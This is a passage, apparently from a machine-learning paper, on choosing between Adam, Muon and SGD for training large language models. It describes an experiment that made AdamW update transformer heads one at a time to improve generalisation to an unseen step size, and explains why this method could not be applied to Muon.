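In practice, the choice for large language models is between Adam and Muon. Ruan and colleagues left SGD out of their language experiments because it does not train such models effectively in that setting, and Dragutinović and colleagues call large-scale training with SGD an unsolved problem. The evidence that SGD finds shared rules therefore comes only from toy models. One way to test this at a larger scale would be to make a faster optimizer learn in the same order. In the transformer for number cycles, Dragutinović and colleagues had AdamW update one head at a time, adding a few more of that head's weights at each stage. The network then did better on the step size it had never seen, but the success varied greatly with the learning rate. They could not apply this method to Muon, because it computes each update from the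 whole weight matrix.
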